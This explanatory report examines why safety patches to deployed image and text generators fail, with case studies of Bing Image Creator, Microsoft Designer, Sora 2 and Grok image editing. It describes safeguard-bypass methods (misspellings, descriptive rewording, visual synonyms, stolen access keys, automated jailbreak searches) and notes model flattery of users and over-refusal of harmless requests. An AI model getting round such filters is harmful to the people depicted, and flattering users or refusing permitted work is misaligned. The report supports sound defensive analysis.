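# Why post-incident safety patches to deployed generative models often fail

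## How a deployed model is patched and what counts as failure

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images or computer code in response to a request. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI run these models as public services with rules on what users may make. Some users break those rules, for instance by generating sexual images of real people or getting help with a cyberattack. When such misuse becomes known, the developer usually changes the running service to stop it, which engineers call a patch or hotfix. A patch can be as small as adding one word to a list of forbidden words or as large as retraining the model. Users have often found ways round these patches, in large part because developers can change only some parts of the service at short notice.

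### The path of a request

Someone who asks an image generator for a forged driving licence sends the request through an entry point, which may be an app, a website, a bot that replies to posts on a social network, or the programming interface (API) that lets other companies build the model into their products. The crudest patch is to turn off a feature, close an entry point or restrict it to certain users. This takes minutes or hours once somebody has decided to do it, but the decision can take longer. In July 2025, a bad update to xAI's chatbot Grok stayed live on the social network X for 16 hours before the company paused the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

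An input filter then checks the request. The simplest kind is a keyword block, which refuses any request containing a listed word or name. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, lets customers put up to 10,000 terms on a block list and says a new term takes effect in about five minutes. OpenAI and Anthropic also use safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage version. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model then compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

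A classifier typically gives each message a score, so a developer can make it stricter within hours by lowering the score at which it blocks. Training it to make a new distinction takes weeks. To let more harmless questions through the biology classifier on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, produced new training data, and then retrained and tested the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) puts this work at "several weeks". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, under government pressure in June 2026, the company had a new cybersecurity classifier ready for the same model in under three weeks.

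The service starts every conversation with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. The prompt is plain text, so a developer can rewrite it the same day a problem is found. OpenAI did so in April 2025, after an update had made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users and encourage their impulses. Staff concluded on a Sunday that the model was misbehaving and released a new system prompt late that night, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Anthropic's system can also add instructions during a conversation to steer the answer if a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

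Developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a way of asking that gets round this training, the filters, or both. The only quick way to change the model is to go back to an earlier version, which helps if that version lacks the fault. OpenAI started its rollback on the Monday after its Sunday-night fix and finished in about 24 hours. Correcting the model takes much longer, because the developer has to repeat part of the training and then test the result for accuracy, safety and general usefulness. GPT-4o had five major updates in roughly its first year in ChatGPT.

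An output filter examines what the model has produced. It can use word lists and classifiers, with the same timings as on the input side. This stage is especially useful for images because the filter judges the picture itself, however the user phrased the request. For its two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also uses classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If the pattern looks dangerous, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model, so a repair made for one does not automatically carry over to the next. A block does not have to end in a refusal. Anthropic sends blocked Fable 5 requests to a less capable model, an arrangement known as a fallback.

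In the last stage, account enforcement, the developer reviews a user's behaviour across many conversations and can warn, restrict or ban the user. It can act within hours of noticing a pattern, but the pattern has to build up first. OpenAI's thresholds for acting also differ between its products. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom its systems have flagged as high-risk.

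### Why quick fixes leave the model's abilities alone

Within a day, a developer can roll a model back to an earlier version or change things outside its parameters, the billions of numbers set by training that determine what the model can do. Developers work outside the parameters partly because it is faster and partly because changing the parameters has side effects. OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o episode was that several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together made the model flatter users. A keyword block may annoy users, but it will not change how the model behaves on other subjects.

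A model's safeguards can vary independently of its abilities. Anthropic's Fable 5, which is available to the public, and Mythos 5, which the company reserves for selected partners, are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

OpenAI has measured the same separation between a model's ability and the blocking of its use. During red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, an automated search found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI tried it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after further repairs it succeeded on none. The repairs stopped this jailbreak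 without reducing the model's underlying ability, so another jailbreak that passed the filters could presumably still use that ability.

Some researchers want to make this kind of repair a standard product. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes that the vendor ship a small block of learned numbers, which the customer attaches in front of every input. The block is a matrix **P** with ℓ rows and *d* columns, where ℓ is the number of positions added before the user's text and *d* is the width of the model's internal representation. Training adjusts **P** using a safer model's behaviour as a guide, while the patched model's parameters stay frozen. The update is small and easy to install, and it leaves the model's own abilities unchanged.

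### The contrast with a software bug

A flaw in ordinary software can usually be traced to a specific place in the code. In an SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and a badly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. The programmer replaces the faulty line with a parameterised query, which marks whatever the user types as data. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that the database engine can then never interpret the input as an instruction. This single edit therefore also blocks attacks at that point in the program that nobody has thought of yet.

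A language model has no such line to replace, because it receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one sequence. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads, with older attacks that tricked programs into misusing their privileges. Those programs could be repaired, but NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises reducing the risk and limiting the damage.

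Filters have a related weakness. A classifier learns the border between allowed and forbidden content from examples, and *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that this border is always an approximation. Better examples make it more accurate but not exact, and an attacker needs only one place where it is wrong. CNAS adds that good defences can still make those places very hard to find.

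A report of misuse gives the developer one input that produced one bad output, but it doesn't lead to the cause the way a crash report often does. Backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model through its training, are an extreme case. *Patcher* (2026) warns that correcting the model's answer to the reported prompt may leave the trigger working in every other prompt.

The contrast does not hold for every part of a service, because much of what surrounds a model is ordinary code. xAI traced Grok's behaviour in July 2025 to outdated instructions that an update had restored, and removed the code responsible. Faults of this kind can be fully repaired.

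### Patch latency, time to bypass and coverage

Patch latency is the time from the first report of a misuse until the fix is in force. It can be measured from the first report to the developer or from the first public report. The two can give very different figures, so anyone reporting latency has to say which they used. The date of the first report to the developer is often missing. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, which leaves many reports without a formal record.

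Time to bypass is the time from when a patch takes effect until someone shows that the same harm can be produced again. Coverage is the share of all the ways to produce a harm, not just the reported one, that the patch blocks.

The forged driving licence can serve as an example, with invented dates and numbers:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | A researcher privately tells the developer that its image generator makes forged licences |
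| 5 March | A newspaper reports the problem |
| 6 March | A keyword block on the document's name takes force in the app and on the website |
| 13 March | A user publishes a new forged licence, made by describing the card without naming it |

Patch latency is four days measured from the report to the developer, or one day measured from the first public report. Time to bypass is seven days. If the developer's testers identify five kinds of wording that produce a licence and four entry points that accept them (the app, the website, a reply bot and the API), there are 20 routes. The keyword block catches two kinds of wording at two entry points, so it stops four routes. Its coverage is 20%, although it stops the reported request every time.

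Real coverage is harder to measure, since nobody can list every route to a forbidden output and attackers write new prompts. Developers instead test against a set of prompts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that 1.09% of prompts written to break the company's rules led the stronger of two image models to show a forbidden picture. The rate ranged from zero for extremism to 2.86% for requests related to wrongdoing. OpenAI limits the finding to that fixed set of prompts and the safeguards as configured for the test.

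### How patches fail

The block on forged licences missed rewordings, as any patch that works on the user's words can be expected to. OpenAI had this problem before it launched its image generator DALL·E 3 in 2023, when testers got forbidden pictures by using harmless words for things that look the same. In its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI called these "visual synonyms" and took them as evidence that input filters needed other layers of protection behind them.

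The block also missed two entry points. Entry points are easy to miss because one model often serves several products, which different teams maintain with different safeguards. OpenAI's testers reached DALL·E 3 through both ChatGPT and the API, and the company noted that the protections sometimes differed, which could lead to different results.

Other patches fail because they block too much. Users complain about false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, so the developer loosens the patch and the original misuse may come back. Developers deliberately accept some false positives by having the classifier block a band of probably harmless requests, called a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones pass. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. About two months later it narrowed the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%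 in its testing. That was a planned change to a launch safeguard, and Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but a developer who loosens a filter in a hurry may skip that check.

Developers also release some changes without testing for a relevant risk. OpenAI's reviewers had discussed the risk of flattery before the GPT-4o update, but no release test measured it, and results from the existing tests looked good. For a patch, the minimum check is to try the reported request again. Microsoft tells its customers to do this once a new block-list term has had five minutes to take effect. A stronger check repeats old attacks on each new version, in case a later change has undone the repair. OpenAI did this with earlier jailbreaks before it released GPT-6 Astra.

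A patch that can be bypassed can still be useful. Suppose that in the week before the keyword block, users made 1,000 attempts at a forged licence, and 900 of those attempts used one of the four routes that the block later closed. If the users behind those 900 attempts give up when the service refuses, the patch prevents 90% of the misuse with a coverage of 20%. Most casual users probably do give up, or at least do not look for an unguarded API.

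Partial protection can also slow a determined user when the harm takes many steps. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the effort rises steeply for an attacker who must find a new jailbreak for each one. The argument is weaker where a single output does the damage, such as a forged licence or a sexual image of a real person, because the user has to get past the patch only once.

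## Blocked words and names: Microsoft's image generators and OpenAI's Sora, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft added DALL·E 3 to Bing Image Creator, the free image generator in its search engine, in late September 2023, and harms of this single-picture kind appeared within days. Over the next six months, three public scandals led the company to tighten restrictions on its image generators. Most of the fixes expanded what the text filter refused. They took between one day and fourteen weeks, depending on the episode and on which report the count starts from.

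### Cartoon characters and the Twin Towers, October 2023

On 4 October 2023, the technology news site 404 Media reported that people were using Bing to make pictures of SpongeBob and other cartoon characters flying planes into the Twin Towers. The OECD's incident monitor listed the case as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported direct harm (*Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters*, 2023). The next day, 404 Media found a guide on the forum 4chan that seemed to use the same method to make propaganda, replacing the cartoon character with an Orthodox Jew. The investigative group Bellingcat counted 254 posts on 4chan's politics board that had linked to the generator since 1 October (*The Folly of DALL-E*, 2023).

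The fix was a keyword block. Writers at The Verge had made pictures like those in the first report. After one of them asked Microsoft for comment, requests containing "twin towers" or "world trade center" produced a content warning, according to The Verge's *Bing's AI image generator tries to block 'twin towers' prompts* (2023). If the block was new, patch latency was about a day from the first public report. Microsoft would not say whether it was new, and Kotaku (2023) described "Twin Towers" and "9/11" as already banned while users were making the pictures. If Kotaku's account is right, users had been getting around an existing block from the start.

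Within hours, by the evening of 5 October, The Verge had bypassed the block and made the towers appear again by describing them without using their name. Microsoft did not dispute the result and said it was adding guardrails and planned to improve its systems. The block did stop requests that named the towers, which a casual imitator would type first.

### Taylor Swift, January 2024

Sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X on 24 January 2024. They drew more than 27 million views in 19 hours before X suspended the account that posted them, NBC New York reported. The next day, 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members used a free Microsoft image generator, according to a report quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. The tool was Microsoft Designer, which also ran on DALL·E 3.

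Designer blocked celebrities' names and sexual words, but users could get around this by misspelling the name slightly and describing a sexual scene without using sexual words. Microsoft strengthened its text filter, and 404 Media confirmed on Monday 29 January that both methods had stopped working, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*. The fix took at most four days from the first public report.

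Microsoft never accepted that its filters had failed. It said that its explicit-content filters had been running and that "we have found no evidence that they were bypassed so far". It could not reproduce the images with its own tools, and according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*, its investigation could not confirm that they came from Designer. Others also doubted the images' origin. NBC New York noted a watermark from an older website known for fake celebrity nudes, and SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft and X respond to Taylor Swift AI misuse* (2024) pointed out that no other outlet had confirmed the Telegram story.

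Microsoft's statement and 404 Media's findings may both be accurate. A filter for explicit content can work as designed and still pass a picture it scores as only suggestive. 404 Media's evidence that the two methods had worked in Designer is also stronger than the evidence that somebody used them to make these images.

There is no clear time to bypass for this patch. VentureBeat asked whether motivated users would find new workarounds, but did not report any. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that 4chan users had for weeks held daily competitions to find words that got past the filters of Designer, DALL·E and similar services, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*. VentureBeat also relayed an objection from Neil Turkewitz, a former recording industry executive, that a fix designed around celebrities may leave less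 famous people exposed.

### Shane Jones's reports, December 2023 to March 2024

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, told his managers on 1 December 2023 that he had found a way round some of DALL·E 3's safeguards. He told GeekWire that he also reported the problem in Microsoft's internal security system, where the case was closed the same day with a suggestion that he write to OpenAI. He wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he published an open letter asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model, but deleted it when Microsoft's lawyers demanded it. Both companies later said they had investigated and that his technique did not bypass their filters, so this first bypass remains disputed.

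Jones kept testing, mostly on Copilot Designer, another Microsoft product built on DALL·E 3, and found that the generator also added harmful content nobody had asked for. A request for a car accident could return a picture of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of the car. A phrase from the abortion debate returned pictures that he called "outright alarming". A request for teenagers playing a game with guns returned many photorealistic pictures of children with assault rifles. His letter to Microsoft's board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), came with more than 200 examples. OpenAI had disclosed part of this problem in October 2023, when it wrote in DALL·E 3's system card that harmless prompts occasionally produced suggestive pictures, especially of women.

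Jones sent the letter on 6 March 2024, along with another to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and told the Associated Press about both (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). Two days later, the news channel CNBC found that Copilot was refusing the terms "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), as well as requests for images of children with assault rifles. Copilot had also begun warning users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Stuff (2024) tried the blocked phrases and was also refused.

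Microsoft's block came two days after the public letters, but 23 days after Jones described the same pictures in a post to the company's senior leaders on 14 February. It came 98 days after his first report on 1 December, although that report concerned a weakness that both companies deny. Microsoft's handling of such reports may explain part of the delay. Jones wrote that the address for responsible AI concerns forwarded messages to five employees and issued no tracking number. A senior leader on Copilot Designer told him that reports sent there never reached the product team.

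Several of the problems remained after the fix. CNBC could still generate images of violent car crashes and images that infringed copyright, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). The generator refused one request from Windows Central for a picture of a car accident, but produced the picture when asked more politely.

The patch also targeted users' words, although the fault was in the model, which produced harmful images from harmless prompts. A blocklist could therefore help only by blocking harmless words. Windows Central found that Copilot would no longer draw a "pro life person". Jones had asked for a much broader measure, the withdrawal of the product until Microsoft had repaired it, and pointed out that Google had just suspended pictures of people in its Gemini chatbot after its own scandal. Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer, though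 it did update some safeguards, according to *Shane Jones*, a case study by AIWI, a group that works with AI whistleblowers.

### How requests get past a word list

Bellingcat concluded from its own tests that Bing had two filters in October 2023. The first seemed to block requests that contained certain keywords. The second withheld a generated image if it detected "unsafe image content".

The first filter compares the letters in a request with a list of blocked words and names. The image model behind it uses the whole request, and has learned from captioned pictures many wordings for the same thing. The block fails whenever a user rewords or respells a listed term and the model still produces the same picture.

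Misspelling is the simplest way to do this. A slightly misspelt name no longer matches the list, but it is close enough for the model to draw the right person. A developer can add misspellings to the list, and Microsoft's refusals in March 2024 covered at least one, "pro choce", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* (2024). But the list grows quickly, because a ten-letter name has more than 500 variants in which one letter is added, dropped, changed or swapped with its neighbour. If the filter needs an exact match, the variants of fewer than 20 such names fill a list of 10,000 terms, the limit Microsoft sets for its Azure customers. Software can look for near matches instead, but it then also refuses innocent words with similar spellings.

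Descriptions are harder to stop because the user leaves the name out. Disney complained in late 2023 that people were using Bing to put its logo on fake film posters, and Microsoft blocked the word "Disney". 404 Media described the studio without naming it and got a slightly blurry version of the logo. A few minutes later the block was gone, and Bing drew perfect logos on request. 404 Media, which called the exercise "keyword whack-a-mole", found that the rules changed several times while its reporter was writing the article.

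Bellingcat found that Bing refused requests that contained "Nazi" or named the best-known concentration camps, but often accepted the names of less famous camps and particular Nazi military units. Whoever writes a blocklist has to think of each term in advance, including obscure ones the model has learned from its training data.

The hardest prompts to block use only harmless words but combine them to produce an offensive image, such as one showing a cartoon character, an aeroplane and a city with two tall towers. A blocklist can't catch these prompts unless it also bans the ordinary words in them. When Bellingcat asked Bing for a cartoon bear in a desert scene, without mentioning any terrorist group, Bing returned a recreation of an Islamic State execution. Three competing generators failed to draw the scene as described. Bing's model, DALL·E 3, was better at following complicated instructions,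 which made it both a better product and easier to misuse in this way.

The output filter can still catch nudity or blood, which are visible in the picture. A picture of a smiling cartoon character in a cockpit contains neither and is offensive only to somebody who recognises the event. Two newer image generators have the same weakness. XSafe AI's *A Safety Report* (2026) tested Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 and found that both reliably suppressed nudity but missed copyright infringement and forbidden political content. XSafe AI attributes this to the difficulty of inferring intent and legal context from pixels alone.

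### Harmless requests refused

Bing's image generator was already blocking innocent requests before the October scandal. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reported that in late September 2023 the generator would not draw "Julius Caesar" or "Marcus Aurelius", even when the prompt had them petting a cat or riding a unicorn. It accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius" alone, as well as Caligula, Nero and Vlad the Impaler. Microsoft said it was taking "a measured approach" and might block prompts that could be harmful even if they did not look harmful.

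After the pictures of the Twin Towers, refusals seem to have become much more common. Windows Central could not get a picture of a man breaking a server rack with a sledgehammer, although the tool had drawn violent zombie scenes a week earlier. Bing Image Creator also had a "surprise me" button that generated a random picture, and TechRadar's *Microsoft reins in Bing AI's Image Creator* reported that Bing blocked the results about a third of the time. The user had typed nothing, so every one of these refusals was a false positive unless the button itself generated prohibited requests.

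PetaPixel's *Bing DALL-E 3 Users Left Frustrated Because of 'Microsoft's Censorship'* (2023) reported that users complained and some gave up on the tool. On 11 October, about a week after the first report, Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said the company was improving the moderation, according to Windows Central's *Bing Image Creator's biggest flaw may soon be fixed by Microsoft* (2023). But in December 2024, Windows Latest (2024) found that the generator still restricted requests containing phrases such as "short black hair".

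Microsoft's filters were therefore too loose and too strict in the same weeks. Blocking more words makes a generator refuse more requests, but it does little to stop requests that avoid those words. People who were not trying to evade the filter are the most likely to be blocked by the added words.

### Suing the users

In December 2024 Microsoft also sued ten unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia over misuse of its models. Its complaint alleged that they had stolen the access keys of paying Azure customers, built software that used the keys to reach DALL·E and bypass its safeguards, and sold this access to others. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that the network had made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

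Legal action worked however requests were worded, because seizing the website and cancelling the stolen keys cut off the people who relied on them. But it was slow. Microsoft said it discovered the stolen keys in July 2024, about five months before it sued. The case also did nothing about other users who found the same gaps through ordinary accounts. Legal action suits organised resale, where a few people supply many, but the 4chan competitions had no supplier to shut down because they needed only free tools and a list of phrases.

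### Sora 2, from September 2025

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. The app had a million downloads in under five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025). Unlike Bing's rules, Sora's at first allowed much of what caused the scandal, so OpenAI had to change its rules before it could enforce them.

When Sora launched, users could make videos of copyrighted characters unless the owner had objected. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised owners a system closer to requiring their permission, and the app began to refuse many named characters. Users went back to the methods that had worked on Bing, misspelling titles and describing characters without naming them.

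Sora users also made videos of real people who had died. Michigan Public (2025) reported lifelike videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and acting out racial stereotypes. Fortune (2025) quotes his daughter Bernice King calling this use of his image "demeaning, disjointed". On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him. Nobody could have reported the misuse before the app launched, so patch latency was at most 16 days.

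The block covered only King, but OpenAI said that representatives of other historical figures could ask for the same, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025). Users had also made videos of the actor Robin Williams, among others. Under this arrangement, each family has to discover the misuse and complain, and a dead person with no active estate has no protection. OpenAI defended the narrow rule by citing "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures". This is a serious argument, since a ban on all historical figures would also block a teacher's video about the civil rights movement.

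Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025) noted that directly beneath OpenAI's announcement, a user posted a fake video of King swearing. The user may have made the video before the pause, so it does not prove a bypass. But it does show that any fix to the generator leaves existing copies in circulation. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, which ended the need to patch the app.

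### Image safeguards in 2026

The developers' newer systems rely much less on word lists. According to the security company Malwarebytes, OpenAI uses text classifiers to check requests for ChatGPT images, then a reasoning model to examine each picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also describes a "thinking mode" in ChatGPT Images 2.0 that can search the web and turn a basic request into a fully worked-out picture. Filtering the user's words becomes less effective as the model adds more of the detail itself.

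In the spring of 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a security company, found that an altered version of a popular prompt made ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent images. They told OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply, the BBC reported in June. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, and say they easily got around the block. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it, and said it had several layers of protection. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Grok, whose image editing caused a separate scandal that year, had the same weakness. The prompt never explicitly asked for sexual or violent pictures, so, as with Jones's car accident prompts, its wording gave a filter little to detect.

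Patching has nevertheless made known attacks much less useful. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) tested automated attacks on current image generators and had people check the results. Some older methods with reported success rates of around 30% or more almost never succeeded under this stricter check. This was partly because earlier studies had counted harmless pictures as successes, and partly because the methods depended on handwritten prompts, which developers can easily patch against.

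One of their experiments tested a quick fix. They trained an attacking program against an image generator with a lenient output filter, and 13% of its attempts succeeded. When they made the filter stricter and changed nothing else, the same program failed every time. Their own method, RISE, keeps searching for new approaches, and about 3% of its prompts still got through an equally strict filter, as scored by an automated judge.

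They then ran RISE against three commercial systems. The table gives the estimated percentage of RISE's prompts that produced a forbidden picture in at least one of three attempts.

| Type of picture | DALL·E 3 (OpenAI, 2023) | Nano Banana 2 (Google, 2026) | GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Graphic violence | 5.4 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| Self-injury | 0.9 | 47.0 | 11.2 |
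| Hateful or dehumanising | 32.9 | 21.3 | 31.0 |
| Suicide | 10.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

The figures for nudity are the most reliable, because people checked every success. Most of the others are estimates from samples, and human judges agreed less often on what counted. The two low figures for DALL·E 3, on violence and self-injury, also come from a different prompt-writing model, so they do not show that the older generator was safer. A long automated search produced these prompts, and ordinary users would succeed far less often. Even so, GPT-Image-2, the newest of the three generators, is well defended against nudity but much less so against violence and hate, which depend more on context.

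Google's generators have similar gaps. *Google's Gemini AI App Generates Controversial Images Despite Content Moderation Claims* summarizes a test by The Verge's Ricker in which Nano Banana Pro readily drew Mickey Mouse flying a plane into the Twin Towers, the scene Microsoft tried to block in October 2023. Yet a user in the lingerie and sleepwear trade complained on Google's forum, in a post titled *Nano Banana Pro*, that the same generator now blocked even neutral product images for online shops.

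At the start of October 2026, The Guardian published tests of image editing in ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, using simulated portraits of women. Several chatbots removed a hijab or other religious head covering on request but refused some requests to take off a dress, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026). They often treated removing a veil as a simple style change. The edited picture shows a woman's hair, which nudity filters are not designed to block, but the edit can be a serious violation for a woman who wears the hijab in public.

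## Grok's image editing: restrictions added in stages, 2026

Nine months before those tests, Grok was altering photographs of women far more freely. In late December 2025, X users began replying to other people's photos, asking Grok to remove the person's clothes or put them in a bikini. Grok's X account is a reply bot, so it posted each edited picture publicly in the same thread. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok and owned X, restricted the feature on 9 January 2026 and again on 14 January. Reporters found that Grok still undressed people through some entry points on the day of the first restriction and the day after the second.

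### Four million images in nine days

xAI had offered sexual content for some time. In August 2025 it introduced a "spicy mode" that made adult images, including full nudity, on Grok's website, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit. Photo editing on X followed on 29 December, the launch date implied in Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*. Two days later Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests to the bot exploded. Writing in The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the bot's output at more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January. In the nine days before that it had posted 311,762.

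To estimate how many of these were sexual, the newspaper ran two AI models over 525,000 of them. One model identified pictures of women and the other classified pictures as sexual or not. Reporters checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million over the nine days.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and campaign group, put the number of sexualised images at more than three million over 11 days. It classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised and applied that share to the total. CCDH included men and children and counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, so its figure should be the higher of the two. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated more than 23,000 overall. A count that small has a margin of error of about a fifth either way, so even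 if CCDH classified every image correctly, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The estimate of 1.8 million averages about 8,300 an hour, so two separate methods give similar rates.

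None of these counts measured whether the people pictured had consented, but most of them probably had not. Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts from the last week of December that mentioned Grok's account for *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report on the case. Nearly all were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. That figure covers all requests to Grok, not only those for images.

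The misuse was public by 2 January at the latest, when French authorities opened an investigation. From that date, patch latency was at least seven days for the first restriction and 12 for the second. At the newspaper's estimated rate, each day of delay added about 200,000 sexualised images of women. xAI had paused the whole bot during the July 2025 episode, so it could have turned off image replies within hours.

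### Paying users only, 9 January

On Friday 9 January, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the same day that the standalone Grok app still made pictures for free. Horvath, reporting for NBC News, found that the reply bot also seemed to have stopped making sexualised deepfakes, even for subscribers. But in the Grok app, on Grok's website and in the Grok tab inside X, users could still remove the clothes from photos of people who had not consented. The time to bypass was effectively zero because the patch had never covered those entry points.

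The patch had a large effect on the reply bot itself. AI Forensics found that about half of the bot's images in the last week of December showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. Verified users, roughly those who pay, made 22% of the bot's images before the restriction and nearly all of them afterwards. If they kept making images at the same rate, the total number of images fell by 78%, and the number showing minimal clothing fell by more than 95%. The paywall alone cannot explain the lower share unless subscribers wanted very different pictures from everyone else, so xAI had probably tightened a filter as well.

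xAI limited the feature to subscribers to stop anonymous users abusing it, according to the German broadcaster DW. Subscribers have card details on file, so in theory the company can identify them more easily if they misuse the tool, Fortune (2026) explained. The experts, regulators and victims whose reactions Fortune reported did not regard this as a solution. AI Forensics objected that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

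The critics have the stronger argument. Card details may help the police find a user, but only after the bot has published the picture. Anyone who wanted to stay anonymous could also use the free app. The paywall mainly reduced the number of people using the bot. That matters when the harm involves millions of images, but it does little to protect a woman whose harasser has a subscription.

### Revealing clothing, 14 January

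On Wednesday 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The rule applied to subscribers too, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X also introduced geoblocking, so that the Grok account and the Grok tab in X would no longer generate pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear for users in countries where such images are illegal. The technology site TechSpot reported that Britain was one of those countries.

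Matthews (2026) pointed out in The Washington Times that X did not mention Grok's separate website in the announcement. The table compares the new rule for each entry point with what testers found there over about the next week.

| Entry point | Rule announced on 14 January | What still worked | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply bot on X | No editing of real people into revealing clothing, for any user | Leotards and one-piece swimsuits; the bot largely ignored requests for bikinis | Conger and colleagues |
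| Grok inside X | No images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where they are illegal | The Verge undressed women in photos from Britain, with free accounts | TechSpot |
| Grok app | None | Sexual content, made in private | Conger and colleagues |
| Grok website | None | Photorealistic nudity, and uploaded photos edited into bikinis | Matthews |

Only one of the four entry points, the one where everybody could see the results, had a rule that applied worldwide, and the patch worked best there. The app and the website, where only the user sees the picture at first, had no new rule. That initial privacy does little for the person shown if the user then sends the picture around an office or a school.

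xAI controlled all four entry points, so it could have put a single output filter behind them. Filters on other image generators already caught nudity reliably. But xAI was selling nudity as a feature. Musk said Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. A filter for Grok therefore has to distinguish real people from imaginary ones, which is much harder than detecting bare skin.

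For edits, xAI could have taken the simpler option of making Grok refuse, at every entry point, to undress anyone in an uploaded photo, since these photos usually show real people. This would have blocked some legitimate edits, such as a user editing a picture of himself or a shop preparing its swimwear catalogue.

### Men, other garments and missing consent

The 14 January rule also had gaps in what it blocked. The leotards and one-piece swimsuits are the kind of closely related items that a word list misses. Reuters and The Verge found two further gaps that had less to do with vocabulary.

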